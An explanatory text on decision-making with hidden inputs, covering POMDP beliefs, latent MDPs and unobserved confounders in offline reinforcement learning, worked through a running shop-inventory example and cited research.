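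The problem with the two mixed readings was designed to fail this condition, with a variance of 0.235, below the threshold of 0.388. As the theory predicts, a learner given the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning. But the two algorithms learned about as fast as ordinary Q-learning, apparently because they had found further exogenous variation the researchers had not known about. In a third problem, with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, both algorithms clearly outperformed ordinary Q-learning.

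These results are encouraging but narrow. The algorithms find only linear combinations, the second and third problems are themselves linear, and in both the researchers stopped Q-learning long before it reached the best policy. Dietterich and colleagues also leave open how a learner should explore to collect suitable data. If the recorded actions never varied, for example, no test could reveal what they affect.

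### Filtering out what does not matter

Efroni and colleagues study exploration when some inputs affect neither the reward nor the rest of the state. Their learner sees d features, at most k of which matter, and each feature has S possible values. A standard method that treats every combination of features as a separate state needs a number of runs that grows with Sᵈ. With their algorithm, ExoRL, the number grows polynomially with Sᵏ and the logarithm of d. The earlier example had 20 yes-or-no features, three of which matter. Adding 980 irrelevant features would leave Sᵏ unchanged and raise the natural logarithm of d only from 3.0 to 6.9, while the number of combinations would grow from 2²⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

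Such an algorithm can't simply test each feature first and then learn a policy from the relevant ones, because an action may affect a feature too slightly to detect with a reasonable amount of data, or only in a state that the learner must first learn to reach. ExoRL therefore builds a small set of policies period by period, without trying to classify every feature. Together, these policies reach every relevant state about as often as possible, and they use only features that ExoRL has established to be endogenous. ExoRL then uses them to collect data for finding a good policy. Its guarantee assumes that each relevant state is either unreachable or can be reached by some policy with at least a known minimum probability.

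A filter that discarded everything the actions do not affect would also discard useful information such as demand. Suppose a shop learns each evening whether customers will want 10 units or 2 the next day, with equal probability and independently of other days. The shop earns 4 on each unit sold and pays 3 for each unit left overnight. A shopkeeper who uses this information stocks exactly what customers will want, and on average sells 6 units and earns 24 a day.

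The filter leaves only the current stock in the state, and the stock contains no information about tomorrow's demand. If the shopkeeper always fills the shelves to 10 units, average sales are still 6, but 8 units are left over on half the nights. These leftovers cost an average of 12 a day, leaving a profit of 12. Always stocking 2 units earns 8, and every level in between earns less than 12. The filter therefore costs the shop half its profit, even though the shopkeeper has no influence on demand.

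This mistake would not arise with ExoRL, because demand is endogenous in Efroni and colleagues' model. The loss is unrelated to memory, since demand in this example is independent from day to day.

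## Planning with a belief about an input that is never seen

When an input stays hidden, the decision-maker can still estimate it from what is visible. The estimate is a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden input given everything observed so far. If the decision-maker knows how the input behaves, the belief can replace the whole history as the state of an MDP.

### The Bayes update

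Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compares an MDP to a frog jumping between lily pads, and a POMDP to the same pond in fog. The frog no longer knows which pad it is on, but it can gather clues before it jumps. Formally, a POMDP consists of:

- hidden states x and actions a,
- transition probabilities p(x′|x,a),
- observations o, which occur with probability q(o|x′,a),
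- rewards r(x,a),
- an initial belief.

If part of the system is visible, x includes both that part and the hidden input, and the observation includes the visible part.

Let b(x) be the current belief. After action a, and before any new observation, the chance that the next hidden state is x′ is Σ p(x′|x,a) · b(x). The observation o then makes some values of x′ more plausible than others. Bayes' rule multiplies each chance by q(o|x′,a) and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

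b′(x′) = q(o|x′,a) · Σ p(x′|x,a) · b(x) / P(o|b,a).

The denominator P(o|b,a) is the numerator summed over all x′, which is the probability of observing o.

In the shop, the shopkeeper first sees the day's demand, and the regime may then switch overnight. Monahan points out that the two orders are equivalent, although the formula looks slightly different. Let b be the chance, in the morning, that today's regime is busy. Demand is high with probability 0.2 + 0.6b. By closing time, the chance that the day was busy is

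c = 0.8b / (0.2 + 0.6b) if demand was high,
c = 0.2b / (0.8 − 0.6b) if demand was low.

The regime persists with probability 0.9, so the next morning's belief is b′ = 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c.

The delivery is worth 100 × (0.2 + 0.6b) − 60 = 60b − 40, so it is worthwhile when b is above 2/3. If b starts at 0.5, a week might begin like this.

| Morning | Belief b | Value of the delivery | Decision | Demand that day |
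|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −10.0 | Decline | High |
| 2 | 0.740 | 4.4 | Take | High |
| 3 | 0.835 | 10.1 | Take | Low |
| 4 | 0.547 | −7.2 | Decline | High |
| 5 | 0.763 | 5.8 | Take | |

On the fourth morning the regime is more likely to be busy than quiet, but not likely enough to justify taking the delivery. A shopkeeper who acted on the most likely regime would take the delivery and lose 7.2 on average.

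The belief stays between 0.128 and 0.872, however long a run of low or high days lasts, because the regime may have switched overnight. So the delivery is never worthwhile after a low day and always worthwhile after two high days. After a low day and then a high one, the decision depends on earlier days. This policy earns about 3.58 per day in the long run, compared with 3.26 for the best policy with two days of memory.

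### The belief as the state of an MDP

The belief has the Markov property for three reasons. The expected reward of an action is Σ b(x) · r(x,a), which depends on the past only through b. The same is true of P(o|b,a), the probability of each observation. And b, a and o together determine the next belief. The current belief and action therefore fix the odds of every possible next belief, and the Bellman equation becomes

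V(b) = maxₐ { Σ b(x) · r(x,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) · V(b′) },

where the second sum runs over the observations and b′ is the belief that follows each one. A belief of 0.74 in the shop, for example, changes to 0.835 with probability 0.644 and to 0.433 with probability 0.356, whatever sales led to it.

An MDP can therefore represent a problem with a hidden input that has memory, using the belief as its state rather than the visible state or the input. Russo (2023) stresses in *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization* that the hidden quantity is not the state from the decision-maker's perspective, because the decision-maker must be able to compute a state from the data. The belief meets this requirement and, like the full history, always works as a state. In the shop, unlike the history, it remains a single number however many days have passed.

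Building a belief MDP first requires a model that contains the hidden input. The transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) of the visible state are not enough to compute the belief, because they average over that input. An MDP can therefore represent a hidden input with memory if its states are beliefs, but not if they are only the visible states.

### What the belief requires and what it costs

Monahan emphasises that a POMDP takes all its probabilities as known, so the only uncertainty is about the current hidden state. If the probabilities are wrong, the beliefs calculated from them will be wrong too. Suppose the regime persists with probability 0.9, but the shopkeeper thinks the probability is 0.99. After two high days and a low one, the shopkeeper's belief is 0.764 instead of 0.547. The shopkeeper then takes a delivery that seems to be worth 5.8 but is actually worth −7.2.

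A modeller who is unsure of a probability can treat it as another hidden input, one that never changes. If the persistence might be 0.9 or 0.99, there are four combinations of persistence and regime, and the belief assigns a probability to each. The model then accounts for the modeller's uncertainty, but the belief is larger.

The main difficulty is the size of the belief. With N hidden states, a belief consists of N probabilities that add up to 1, so the new MDP has a continuous state even if the original problem was finite. Rounding the probabilities to multiples of 0.01 gives 101 possible beliefs for the shop, but about 4 trillion for a problem with ten hidden states. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, call this the curse of dimensionality. Planning directly with histories avoids it but leads to the "curse of history", exponential growth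 in the number of histories.

Exact calculation is possible for short horizons. A complete plan specifies what to do after every sequence of observations. Its expected reward is a linear function of the belief, because it is the average of the plan's rewards from each hidden state, weighted by the belief. The value V(b) is the highest of these linear functions at b. On the shop's last day there are two plans, with values 0 and 60b − 40, which are equal at b = 2/3. But with two actions, two observations and five periods, there are 2³¹ plans, or about 2 billion. Practical algorithms discard plans that are not the best for any belief, which reduces the number of plans but doesn't stop it from growing with the horizon.

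Complexity theory suggests that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, review the known results:

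- Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard.
- Later work showed that even getting within a fixed distance of the optimal value is PSPACE-hard.
- With an infinite horizon and discounting, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value.

Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. A proof that P differs from NP would confirm this, but that question was still open in November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The hardness results also concern the worst case, and some POMDPs, such as the shop, can be solved with a pocket calculator.

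### Hidden inputs that actions neither change nor reveal

The shop is easy partly because deliveries affect neither the regime nor what the shopkeeper learns about it. Bishop and White (2021), in *Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments*, study this situation in general. Let x be the hidden input, y an input that the decision-maker sees after acting, and s the visible state. In the shop, x is the regime and y is the demand. Bishop and White call a POMDP separable if it meets two conditions:

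1. P(y,x′|s,x,a) = P(y,x′|x);
2. P(s′|y,x′,s,x,a) = p(s′|s,a,y).

The first condition means that the visible state and the action do not influence the hidden input or the evidence about it. The second means that the hidden input affects the next visible state only through y.

Multiplying the two gives the joint probability of y, x′ and s′, and Bayes' rule then gives

b′(x′) = Σ b(x) · P(y,x′|x) · p(s′|s,a,y) / Σ b(x) · P(y,x″|x) · p(s′|s,a,y),

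where the upper sum runs over x and the lower one over x and x″. The factor p(s′|s,a,y) is the same in every term, so it cancels:

b′(x′) = Σ b(x) · P(y,x′|x) / P(y|b).

The belief update no longer contains the action or the visible state. Two shopkeepers who saw the same demand have the same belief, even if one took every delivery and the other took none. A forecaster could compute the beliefs without knowing the shop's decisions. The belief is therefore itself a visible input with the Markov property, so adding it to the state gives a working augmented state (s,b), just as adding a visible input did in the previous section.

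In this model, estimation and control can be handled separately, but the controller still needs the whole belief. Russo describes a stronger separation in problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and noisy measurements, where the best action depends only on the mean of the hidden state, as if that mean were the true state. A single best guess is not enough in general, as the fourth morning in the shop shows.

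### Base-stock levels that follow the belief

Separation also preserves simple policies. A base-stock policy orders enough goods to bring the stock up to a certain level, and orders nothing if the stock is already above it. Such policies are optimal in many ordinary inventory MDPs.

To see why they survive, suppose that orders arrive at once, unmet demand waits until the next day, and the purchase price does not matter. Let z be the stock after ordering, so the next day begins with z − y. For each demand y, the cost of leftovers or shortages is a convex function of z. If the future cost is convex in the stock, it is also convex in z. The expected total weights these functions by P(y|b), which the order does not affect, so it is also convex and has a single lowest region. The best policy is to order up to its lowest point, S(b), or to order nothing if the stock is already higher. The resulting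 cost is flat up to S(b) and then rises along the convex curve, so it is convex in the starting stock, and the same argument applies to the period before.

Suppose customers want 10 units on a high day and 6 on a low day, and each unit left over or short costs 1 per night. Between 6 and 10, each extra unit saves 1 if demand is high and costs 1 if it is low, so the shop should stock 10 units if b is above 0.5 and 6 otherwise. It can ignore the future because at most 4 units are ever left over, which is below either level. Bishop and White prove that this shortcut works if the remaining stock never exceeds the next day's level, even when deliveries take several periods.

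Their general theorem covers other properties that are preserved by averaging, such as a value that always rises with the stock. This qualifies Monahan's earlier claim that imperfect observation "invariably" destroys the structure of the optimal policy. Monahan's example was machines whose owner can pay for an inspection. Such problems are not separable, because the actions affect what the owner knows.

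Bishop and White also tested policies based on an estimated model. They simulated an inventory with three hidden market conditions, in which average demand was 10, 20 or 25. As the training data grew, a policy based on a fitted model came closer to one based on the true model, but the improvement then levelled off. They attribute this plateau to the fitting method, which can settle on a poor solution however much data it has.

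### When a shop sees sales but not demand

Researchers call demand censored when a shop that runs out of stock records only its sales. Suppose the shop in the last example has no record of the customers it couldn't serve. With 6 units in stock, it sells 6 whether demand is 6 or 10, so the day's sales contain no information about the regime. With 7 units, it sells 7 on a high day and 6 on a low day, so stocking one more unit reveals the demand.

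The Bayes update weights each x by P(demand ≥ z|x) after a day when the shop sells all z units, and by P(demand = sales|x) after a day when it sells fewer. The stock z now appears in the formula and does not cancel, so the action affects the evidence and the first condition for separability fails. The proof for base-stock policies also fails, because the order changes the beliefs that enter the future cost. Lost sales alone do not break the separation, since a shop that recorded unmet requests would still see the full demand.

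Suppose the shop with the extra delivery sells out of its regular stock every day, so the shopkeeper learns whether demand was high only by taking the delivery and seeing whether it sells. On a day without a delivery, the belief changes only because the regime may switch: b′ = 0.1 + 0.8b. A shopkeeper who starts at 0.5 and takes only deliveries that are worthwhile on the day will decline the first one. The next morning's belief is again 0.5, so the shopkeeper declines again and never earns anything from the extra delivery.

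If the shopkeeper takes the first delivery anyway and continues until the first low day, that delivery loses 10 on average, but it also reveals whether demand was high. After one high day, the next delivery is worth 4.4, and after two it is worth 10.1. Allowing for the chance that the run ends early, the later deliveries bring in 15.3 on average, for a net gain of 5.3. The first delivery is therefore worth taking despite its expected loss, because it helps the shopkeeper find out whether later deliveries would be profitable.

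Whether the experiment is profitable depends on how heavily the shopkeeper discounts future earnings. With a discount factor of 0.9, its net gain falls to 0.3, and with 0.8 it becomes a loss of 2.9. Without discounting, a shopkeeper who repeats the experiment after every ten days without a delivery earns about 0.3 per day. A better rule might earn more, but no more than the 3.58 per day the shopkeeper could earn by always seeing the demand.

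Russo uses online advertisements to make the same point. A website that always shows the advertisement with the highest estimated click rate may never learn that another one is better. This problem can arise even when actions don't affect the hidden quantity. In another of Russo's examples, a music app can neither observe nor influence whether a listener is at the gym, but the songs it recommends affect what it can learn.

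### Hidden modes and latent MDPs

The hidden-mode MDP of Choi, Yeung and Zhang is one of two reinforcement learning models that describe hidden inputs of this kind. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), the environment is always in one of a small number of modes, each an MDP with its own dynamics. The decision-maker sees the state but not the mode, and the mode changes at random. A later variant gives each mode a random duration, which suits a tourist season better than a fixed daily chance of switching.

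Because actions do not affect the mode, the model has fewer transition probabilities than a general POMDP. With 3 modes, 10 states and 4 actions, it has 3 × 4 × 10² = 1,200 within the modes and 9 between them. A general POMDP with the same 30 combinations of mode and state would need 4 × 30² = 3,600.

If Tₘ(s′|s,a) is the transition probability in mode m, the belief update is

b′(m′) ∝ Σ P(m′|m) · b(m) · Tₘ(s′|s,a),

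where ∝ means that one then divides by the total. The action usually remains in this formula, because some actions distinguish the modes better than others. The standard planning method also requires a known model. When the model is unknown, *RLCD*, a method described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020), keeps several candidate models and treats the one with the smallest prediction error as the current mode.

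*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) defines a latent MDP as a set of M MDPs. The mode, which determines which MDP applies, is drawn at random at the start of each run and stays fixed for all H periods. The learner never finds out which MDP was drawn. A doctor faces this problem when treating a series of patients who have unknown types of the same illness.

Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that planning is PSPACE-hard even in this restricted model, a known latent MDP, so the difficulty does not come from actions that change the hidden state. But with M equally likely MDPs and rewards that are never negative, some policy without memory always earns at least 1/M of the optimum. One such policy is to follow, in every run, the best policy for the MDP that offers the highest reward.

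Learning an unknown latent MDP can take a very large number of runs. Kwon and colleagues construct a case with M MDPs, S states and A actions in which any learner needs on the order of (SA/M)ᴹ/ε² runs to come within ε of the optimum. As with a combination lock, only one sequence of M actions earns a reward, and a wrong sequence gives no hint about the right one. Even the right sequence earns the reward in only one of the MDPs. With 15 states and 3 actions, (SA/M)ᴹ is about 500 for two MDPs and about 450,000 for seven. The bound grows exponentially with the number of MDPs but not with the length of the run, so *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) treats the number of MDPs as a small constant.

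The difficulty disappears if the learner is told after each run which MDP applied, so that it sees the input late instead of never. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret over K runs is at most about HS√(MAHK), so the number of runs needed grows only polynomially. In their simulations with seven MDPs, this algorithm found the optimal policy. A version that had to infer the MDP from each run did equally well when started from a good initial model, but got stuck on a worse policy when started from a random one. A hint at the start of a run helps less reliably. In the hard case of *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023), the hint is useless in some runs, and learning from those runs alone again requires exponentially many runs.

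Long runs also help if the MDPs differ enough. Suppose that, for every state and action, the next-state probabilities of any two MDPs differ by at least δ in total variation. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) proves that to learn from a polynomial number of runs, each run must last at least about log(M/ε)/δ² periods, and that slightly longer runs are enough. That is roughly how long it takes to identify the MDP from the data. For a shop whose regime never switches, M = 2 and δ = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 15 days, ignoring constants. If the chances of high demand were 0.55 and 0.45, it would give about 530 days.

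### How much memory is enough

A decision-maker may not need the exact belief. The best policies for the shop earn the following amounts per day, depending on how many days of sales the shopkeeper remembers.

| Days remembered | Average gain per day |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 3.26 |
| 3 | 3.44 |
| 4 | 3.55 |
| All | 3.58 |

Four days are enough for 99% of the possible gain. Most guarantees for short memories rely on filter stability, the fast forgetting of old information described earlier. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) argues that guarantees for a fixed window seem hopeless without it, since crucial information could lie arbitrarily far in the past. According to *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026), the two main ways to ensure fast forgetting are to assume that the observations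 are informative or that the transitions and observations mix strongly enough to erase old differences.

Golowich and colleagues prove a bound for POMDPs with informative observations. They call a POMDP γ-observable if the observation probabilities under any two beliefs differ by at least γ times as much as the beliefs do. (This γ is not the discount factor.) In the shop γ is 0.6, because a difference of 0.1 in the chance of a busy regime changes the chance of high demand by 0.06. Suppose one observer starts with the correct belief and another starts by treating all hidden states as equally likely. If both see the same data, the expected difference between their beliefs after t periods is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ times the number of hidden states. For the shop, this guarantees an expected difference below 0.01 after 39 days. The table suggests that the guarantee is very cautious, but it holds for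 any transition probabilities, including those of a regime that never switches.

A short window makes planning faster. For a fixed γ, the algorithm of Golowich and colleagues finds a nearly optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the time grows roughly like n to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which is far fewer than the 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ but still too many to run in practice.

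Golowich and colleagues also proved that no algorithm could be much faster, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published faster algorithms for 3-SAT, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The lower bound for observable POMDPs is therefore no longer established, and neither is a similar one by Chen and colleagues for latent MDPs. Slightly weaker bounds may still hold, because the new algorithms are only a little faster than exponential. The PSPACE-hardness of general planning does not depend on the hypothesis.

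Dobson and colleagues found a way to plan in quasi-polynomial time without forgetting. They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule correctly guesses the hidden state from the latest observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. In the shop, guessing "busy" after high demand and "quiet" after low demand is right with probability 0.8. The chance that three such guesses in a row are wrong is 0.2³ = 0.008. A planner who knew which guess was right could start from that state and ignore everything before it. The planner doesn't know, so the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess, along with the recent actions and observations. This summary is small even when the exact belief depends on the entire past.

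Decodability is also easier to check than observability, because a linear programme finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard. Decodability covers cases that observability excludes. Observability requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, but in a hidden-mode MDP with M modes the decision-maker may see only the visible state, which leaves M possibilities each time. Guessing the mode at random is right with probability 1/M, so the problem is 1/M-decodable. As long as the hidden input has only a few possible values, the theorem guarantees quasi-polynomial planning, regardless of the number of visible states or the length of the input's memory.

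## Hidden inputs in recorded data

The methods in the previous section need known probabilities. In practice, someone usually has to estimate them from records of past decisions, and those records may omit an input that the decision-maker could see. The estimates can then be badly wrong, even if the omitted input is independent from one day to the next. This problem differs from the earlier one, where apparent transition probabilities depend on the policy because a hidden input depends on its own past values.

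### A manager who senses demand

Suppose demand at the shop is high with probability 1/2 each day, independently of other days. As before, a delivery earns 40 on a high day and loses 60 on a low day. The manager can often sense in the morning how busy the day will be, and orders a delivery on 90% of high days and 10% of low days. The books list each delivery and what it earned, but not the demand on days without a delivery. A typical 100 days look like this.

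| | High demand | Low demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No delivery | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The average gain per delivery in the books is (45 × 40 − 5 × 60) / 50 = 30, so a new owner who cannot sense demand might decide to order every day. That policy loses money, with an average gain of (50 × 40 − 50 × 60) / 100 = −10 per day. On the days when the manager declined, a delivery would have earned (5 × 40 − 45 × 60) / 50 = −50 on average, but these losses do not appear in the books because the manager avoided them.

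Statisticians call such an input an unobserved confounder. It affects both the recorded action and the outcome, and the records omit it. The frequency with which s′ follows s and a in the records is

P(s′|s,a) = Σ P(w|s,a) · 1{f(s,a,w) = s′},

while the probability of reaching s′ after choosing a deliberately is

P(s′|s,do(a)) = Σ P(w) · 1{f(s,a,w) = s′}.

The notation do(a) means that someone sets the action to a without regard to the hidden input. The two formulas differ only in the weights on w. In the books, a delivery is evidence of high demand, so P(high|delivery) = 0.9. But ordering a delivery does not make demand high, so the owner should use P(high) = 0.5. The formulas agree if the recorded decisions relied only on information that is also in the records, an assumption called "no unmeasured confounders". *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*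 (2026) notes that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible.

Confounding can also reverse the ranking of two actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic whose patients' ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, treatment A cures everyone below 0.4 and treatment B everyone below 0.3, so A is better. But the doctors give A only to patients at 0.8 or above, and B to everyone else. In the records, A cures nobody and B cures 37.5% of the patients who receive it (0.3/0.8).

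### An MDP with unobserved confounders

Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, build this problem into the MDP. In each period of their model:

1. The hidden input takes a value w.
2. The person whose decisions enter the records chooses a = g(s,w), which may depend on w.
3. The reward, which is 0 or 1, depends on s, a and w.
4. The state moves to f(s,a,w).

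A new policy replaces the rule g and changes nothing else. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly add that the inputs are independent over time and always have the same distribution.

In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's examples, an attendant at a job-training centre accepts or rejects applicants. The attendant considers each applicant's health and family circumstances, which both affect later salary, but does not record them. Suppose the four combinations of health and circumstances are equally likely. In the recorded data, applicants in one of the two salary bands have a 0.3 chance of still being in that band at the next visit, whether or not the attendant accepted them. If the centre accepted everyone, or rejected everyone, the chance would be 0.525.

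Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the Markov property holds in their model for any policy based on the visible state, so an MDP with the right probabilities represents the system correctly. The recorded process also has the Markov property, but with different probabilities, so the analyst cannot detect the confounding by testing whether the past helps to predict the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses a slightly broader model, in which the hidden input's distribution may depend on the current state, and stresses that the Bellman equation must use the probabilities for deliberate actions.

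### The intended action as evidence

The manager's hunches can still be useful after the new owner takes over the decisions. Suppose the owner asks each morning whether the manager would order. After a yes, the delivery is worth 30, and after a no it is worth −50. The manager says yes half the time, so following the advice earns 0.5 × 30 = 15 per day. Without the advice, the best policy is never to order, which earns 0. A manager who was wrong as often as this one is right would be just as useful, because the owner could do the opposite of what the manager advised.

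Zhang and Bareinboim generalise this idea. Let i be the action the person intends to take. Standard algorithms look for the best policy of the form π(s), but the best policy of the form π(s,i) may do better, as it does in the shop. It can't do worse, because every policy π(s) is also a policy π(s,i) that ignores i. If there are no unobserved confounders, i adds nothing useful to the state and the two policies are equally good. The pair (s,i) also has the Markov property, so an ordinary learning algorithm can use it as an augmented state.

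An algorithm that tries actions at random and ignores intentions misses this gain however long it runs. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, had already found the problem in bandits, decision problems with a single state. Suppose that in each round one of two slot machines, chosen at random, pays 1, and that the player is always drawn to the other one. Any rule that ignores the player's inclination wins half the time, while always choosing the machine the player is not drawn to wins every time.

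The method works only if the person forms an intention before the action is fixed and keeps forming intentions the same way. A manager who expects to be overruled, for example, might stop paying attention to the street.

### A doctor who does worse than chance

Zhang and Bareinboim tested the idea on a simulated doctor who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The records contain the patient's corticosteroid level, which is low or high, but not the patient's mood or wealth, which affect both the doctor's decision and the outcome. All four combinations of mood and wealth are equally likely. Averaging over them gives the following chances of a healthy result.

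| Corticosteroid level | Doctor's choice | Same treatment for everyone | Opposite of doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The middle column is the same whether everyone gets the drug or nobody does. A randomised trial would therefore find no difference in immediate health between the two treatments, even though choosing the right one for each patient matters a great deal.

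The researchers compared three versions of MORMAX, an algorithm for learning in MDPs, over 250 episodes and averaged the results of 800 runs. The standard version earned a total reward of 13,278, and a version that included the doctor's intended action in the state earned 20,335. A third version also used the doctor's records and earned 20,574. The records are valid for cases where the patient receives the treatment the doctor intended, so this version only had to learn what happens when the patient receives a different one.

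In another simulation, the decision-maker's own choices were the best possible. In one state, those choices succeeded 85% of the time on average, against 55% for either fixed action. Standard algorithms did no better than random guessing, so replacing the decision-maker with one of them would have lowered the success rate. In a third simulation, the confounding did not affect which action was best, and using the intended action brought no gain. The researchers invented all the probabilities, so the results do not show how much can be learned from real doctors' intentions.

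The gain can be much smaller when the visible state supports a good policy. In an inventory example by Bareinboim and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9, the manager's own policy has a value of 1, compared with 8.2 for the best policy based on the stock alone and 9 for always doing the opposite of what the manager intends.

### Would more records help?

More data does not remove the error. The average gain in the shop's books will typically be within 3 of 30 after 100 recorded deliveries and within 0.3 after 10,000, so the new owner becomes more and more certain of a wrong value.

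No quantity of these records is enough to work out what ordering every day would earn, because a different shop could produce records with the same statistical pattern. Suppose that demand in a second shop is high on 90% of days and the manager tosses a coin to decide whether to order. Its books also contain a delivery on half of all days, and 90% of those deliveries make money. But ordering every day earns 30 in this shop and −10 in the original one.

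Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any environment in their class, there is another with the same recorded transition frequencies and average rewards but different probabilities when someone chooses the actions deliberately. The Markov property therefore does not determine the best policy, "however many samples are provided". The owner needs a different kind of data or further assumptions to find it.

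### Experiments and fuller records

The most direct solution is to record what the manager saw. If the shop's books listed demand on every day, the owner could average the delivery's profit over high and low days in their true proportions: 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. In general, the analyst calculates an action's outcome for each value of the missing variable and weights the results by how often each value occurs. This works only if the variable accounts for all the confounding and the records contain the action at every value that matters.

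Otherwise, the owner can run an experiment, for instance by tossing a coin each morning to decide on the delivery. The coin is independent of demand, so if the manager never overrides it, the average gain per delivery tends towards −10. After 200 days and about 100 deliveries, the average will typically be within 5 of −10. The owner loses 5 per day during the experiment instead of earning 15 under the manager, so the experiment costs about 4,000 in total. Its result applies to later decisions only if the distribution of demand stays the same.

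If the owner writes down the manager's intention before each toss, the owner can also estimate the two values 30 and −50 from the same 200 days. Bareinboim and colleagues call this counterfactual randomisation. Their algorithm for bandits with K actions has regret over T rounds of at most a constant times K√(T log T), compared with the best policy that uses the intended action. For some bandits, any algorithm that ignores the intention has regret of at least 0.5T.

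Confounded records can also help a learner that will later experiment for itself. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) uses them to construct additional rewards that guide the learner.

### Proxy variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that contains information about the hidden input. Suppose a café next to the shop is full on 80% of high-demand days and 30% of low-demand days. The owner can learn these percentages from the days with a delivery, when demand can be inferred from whether the goods sold. The café was full on 55% of all days, so the share h of high-demand days satisfies 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.55, which gives h = 0.5. Ordering every day therefore earns −10.

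The same calculation can be done by giving each day a score of 80 if the café was full and −120 if it was not. The average score is 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 120 = 40 on high-demand days and 0.3 × 80 − 0.7 × 120 = −60 on low-demand days. These averages equal the delivery's gains, so the average score over all days, 0.55 × 80 − 0.45 × 120 = −10, is the value of ordering every day. Such a score is called a bridge function. It uses only recorded variables, but its average matches a quantity that depends on the hidden input.

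This method has two main requirements. First, among days with the same demand, whether the café is full must be unrelated to the manager's decision, so the manager must not use it as a clue. Second, how often the café is full must depend strongly enough on demand. If it were full on 52% of high days and 48% of low days, the scores would have to be 1,240 and −1,260, and small sampling errors would make the result unreliable. If the percentages were equal, no suitable scores would exist.

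When the outcome does not reveal the hidden input, the analyst usually needs two proxies. In *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) presented what they believe was the first method for evaluating a new policy from recorded POMDP data, and warned that errors can be arbitrarily large. Recent work makes different assumptions about the proxies. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) uses additional proxies for the reward, which may be related to the action only through the observed and hidden states. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that bridge functions exist and that the proxies satisfy a completeness condition (roughly, that they vary enough to determine the answer).

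Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use past and current observations as the two proxies. They note that this fails if the hidden input is redrawn independently in each period, because past observations then contain no information about it. Yesterday's sales would therefore be useless as a proxy in this shop, but could help in the original one, where the regime lasts. The correction relies on the same persistence that makes an MDP on the visible state wrong.

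A test of the method used simulated intensive-care patients with four recorded health states and an unrecorded risk level, low or high, that the doctor could see. The method obtained about 1.4% more reward than one that treated the records as complete, and it predicted the patients' health more accurately from the second step onward. The gain may be small partly because the method corrects only the reward and keeps the recorded transition frequencies, which are also confounded. The theory also assumes that certain matrices are invertible. Taken literally, this assumption cannot hold in the simulation, because four health states cannot distinguish eight combinations of health and risk.

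### Bounds

Without experiments or proxies, the owner can still calculate a range. Let q be the unknown chance of high demand on days when the manager declined. Ordering every day earns

0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (100q − 60) = 50q − 15,

which lies between −15 and 35. This range is certain but too wide to settle whether to order.

Limiting the confounding narrows the range. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the marginal sensitivity model, in which knowing the hidden input may multiply or divide the odds of the recorded action by at most a parameter Λ. In the shop's books, the overall odds of a delivery are 1 to 1, so Λ = 2 means the odds were at most 2 to 1 on high days and at least 1 to 2 on low days. The results for different limits are as follows.

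| Limit Λ | Daily gain from ordering every day |
|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 30 |
| 2 | 25 to 32.5 |
| 5 | 10 to 34 |
| 7 | 0 to 34.3 |
| 9 | −10 to 34.4 |
| None | −15 to 35 |

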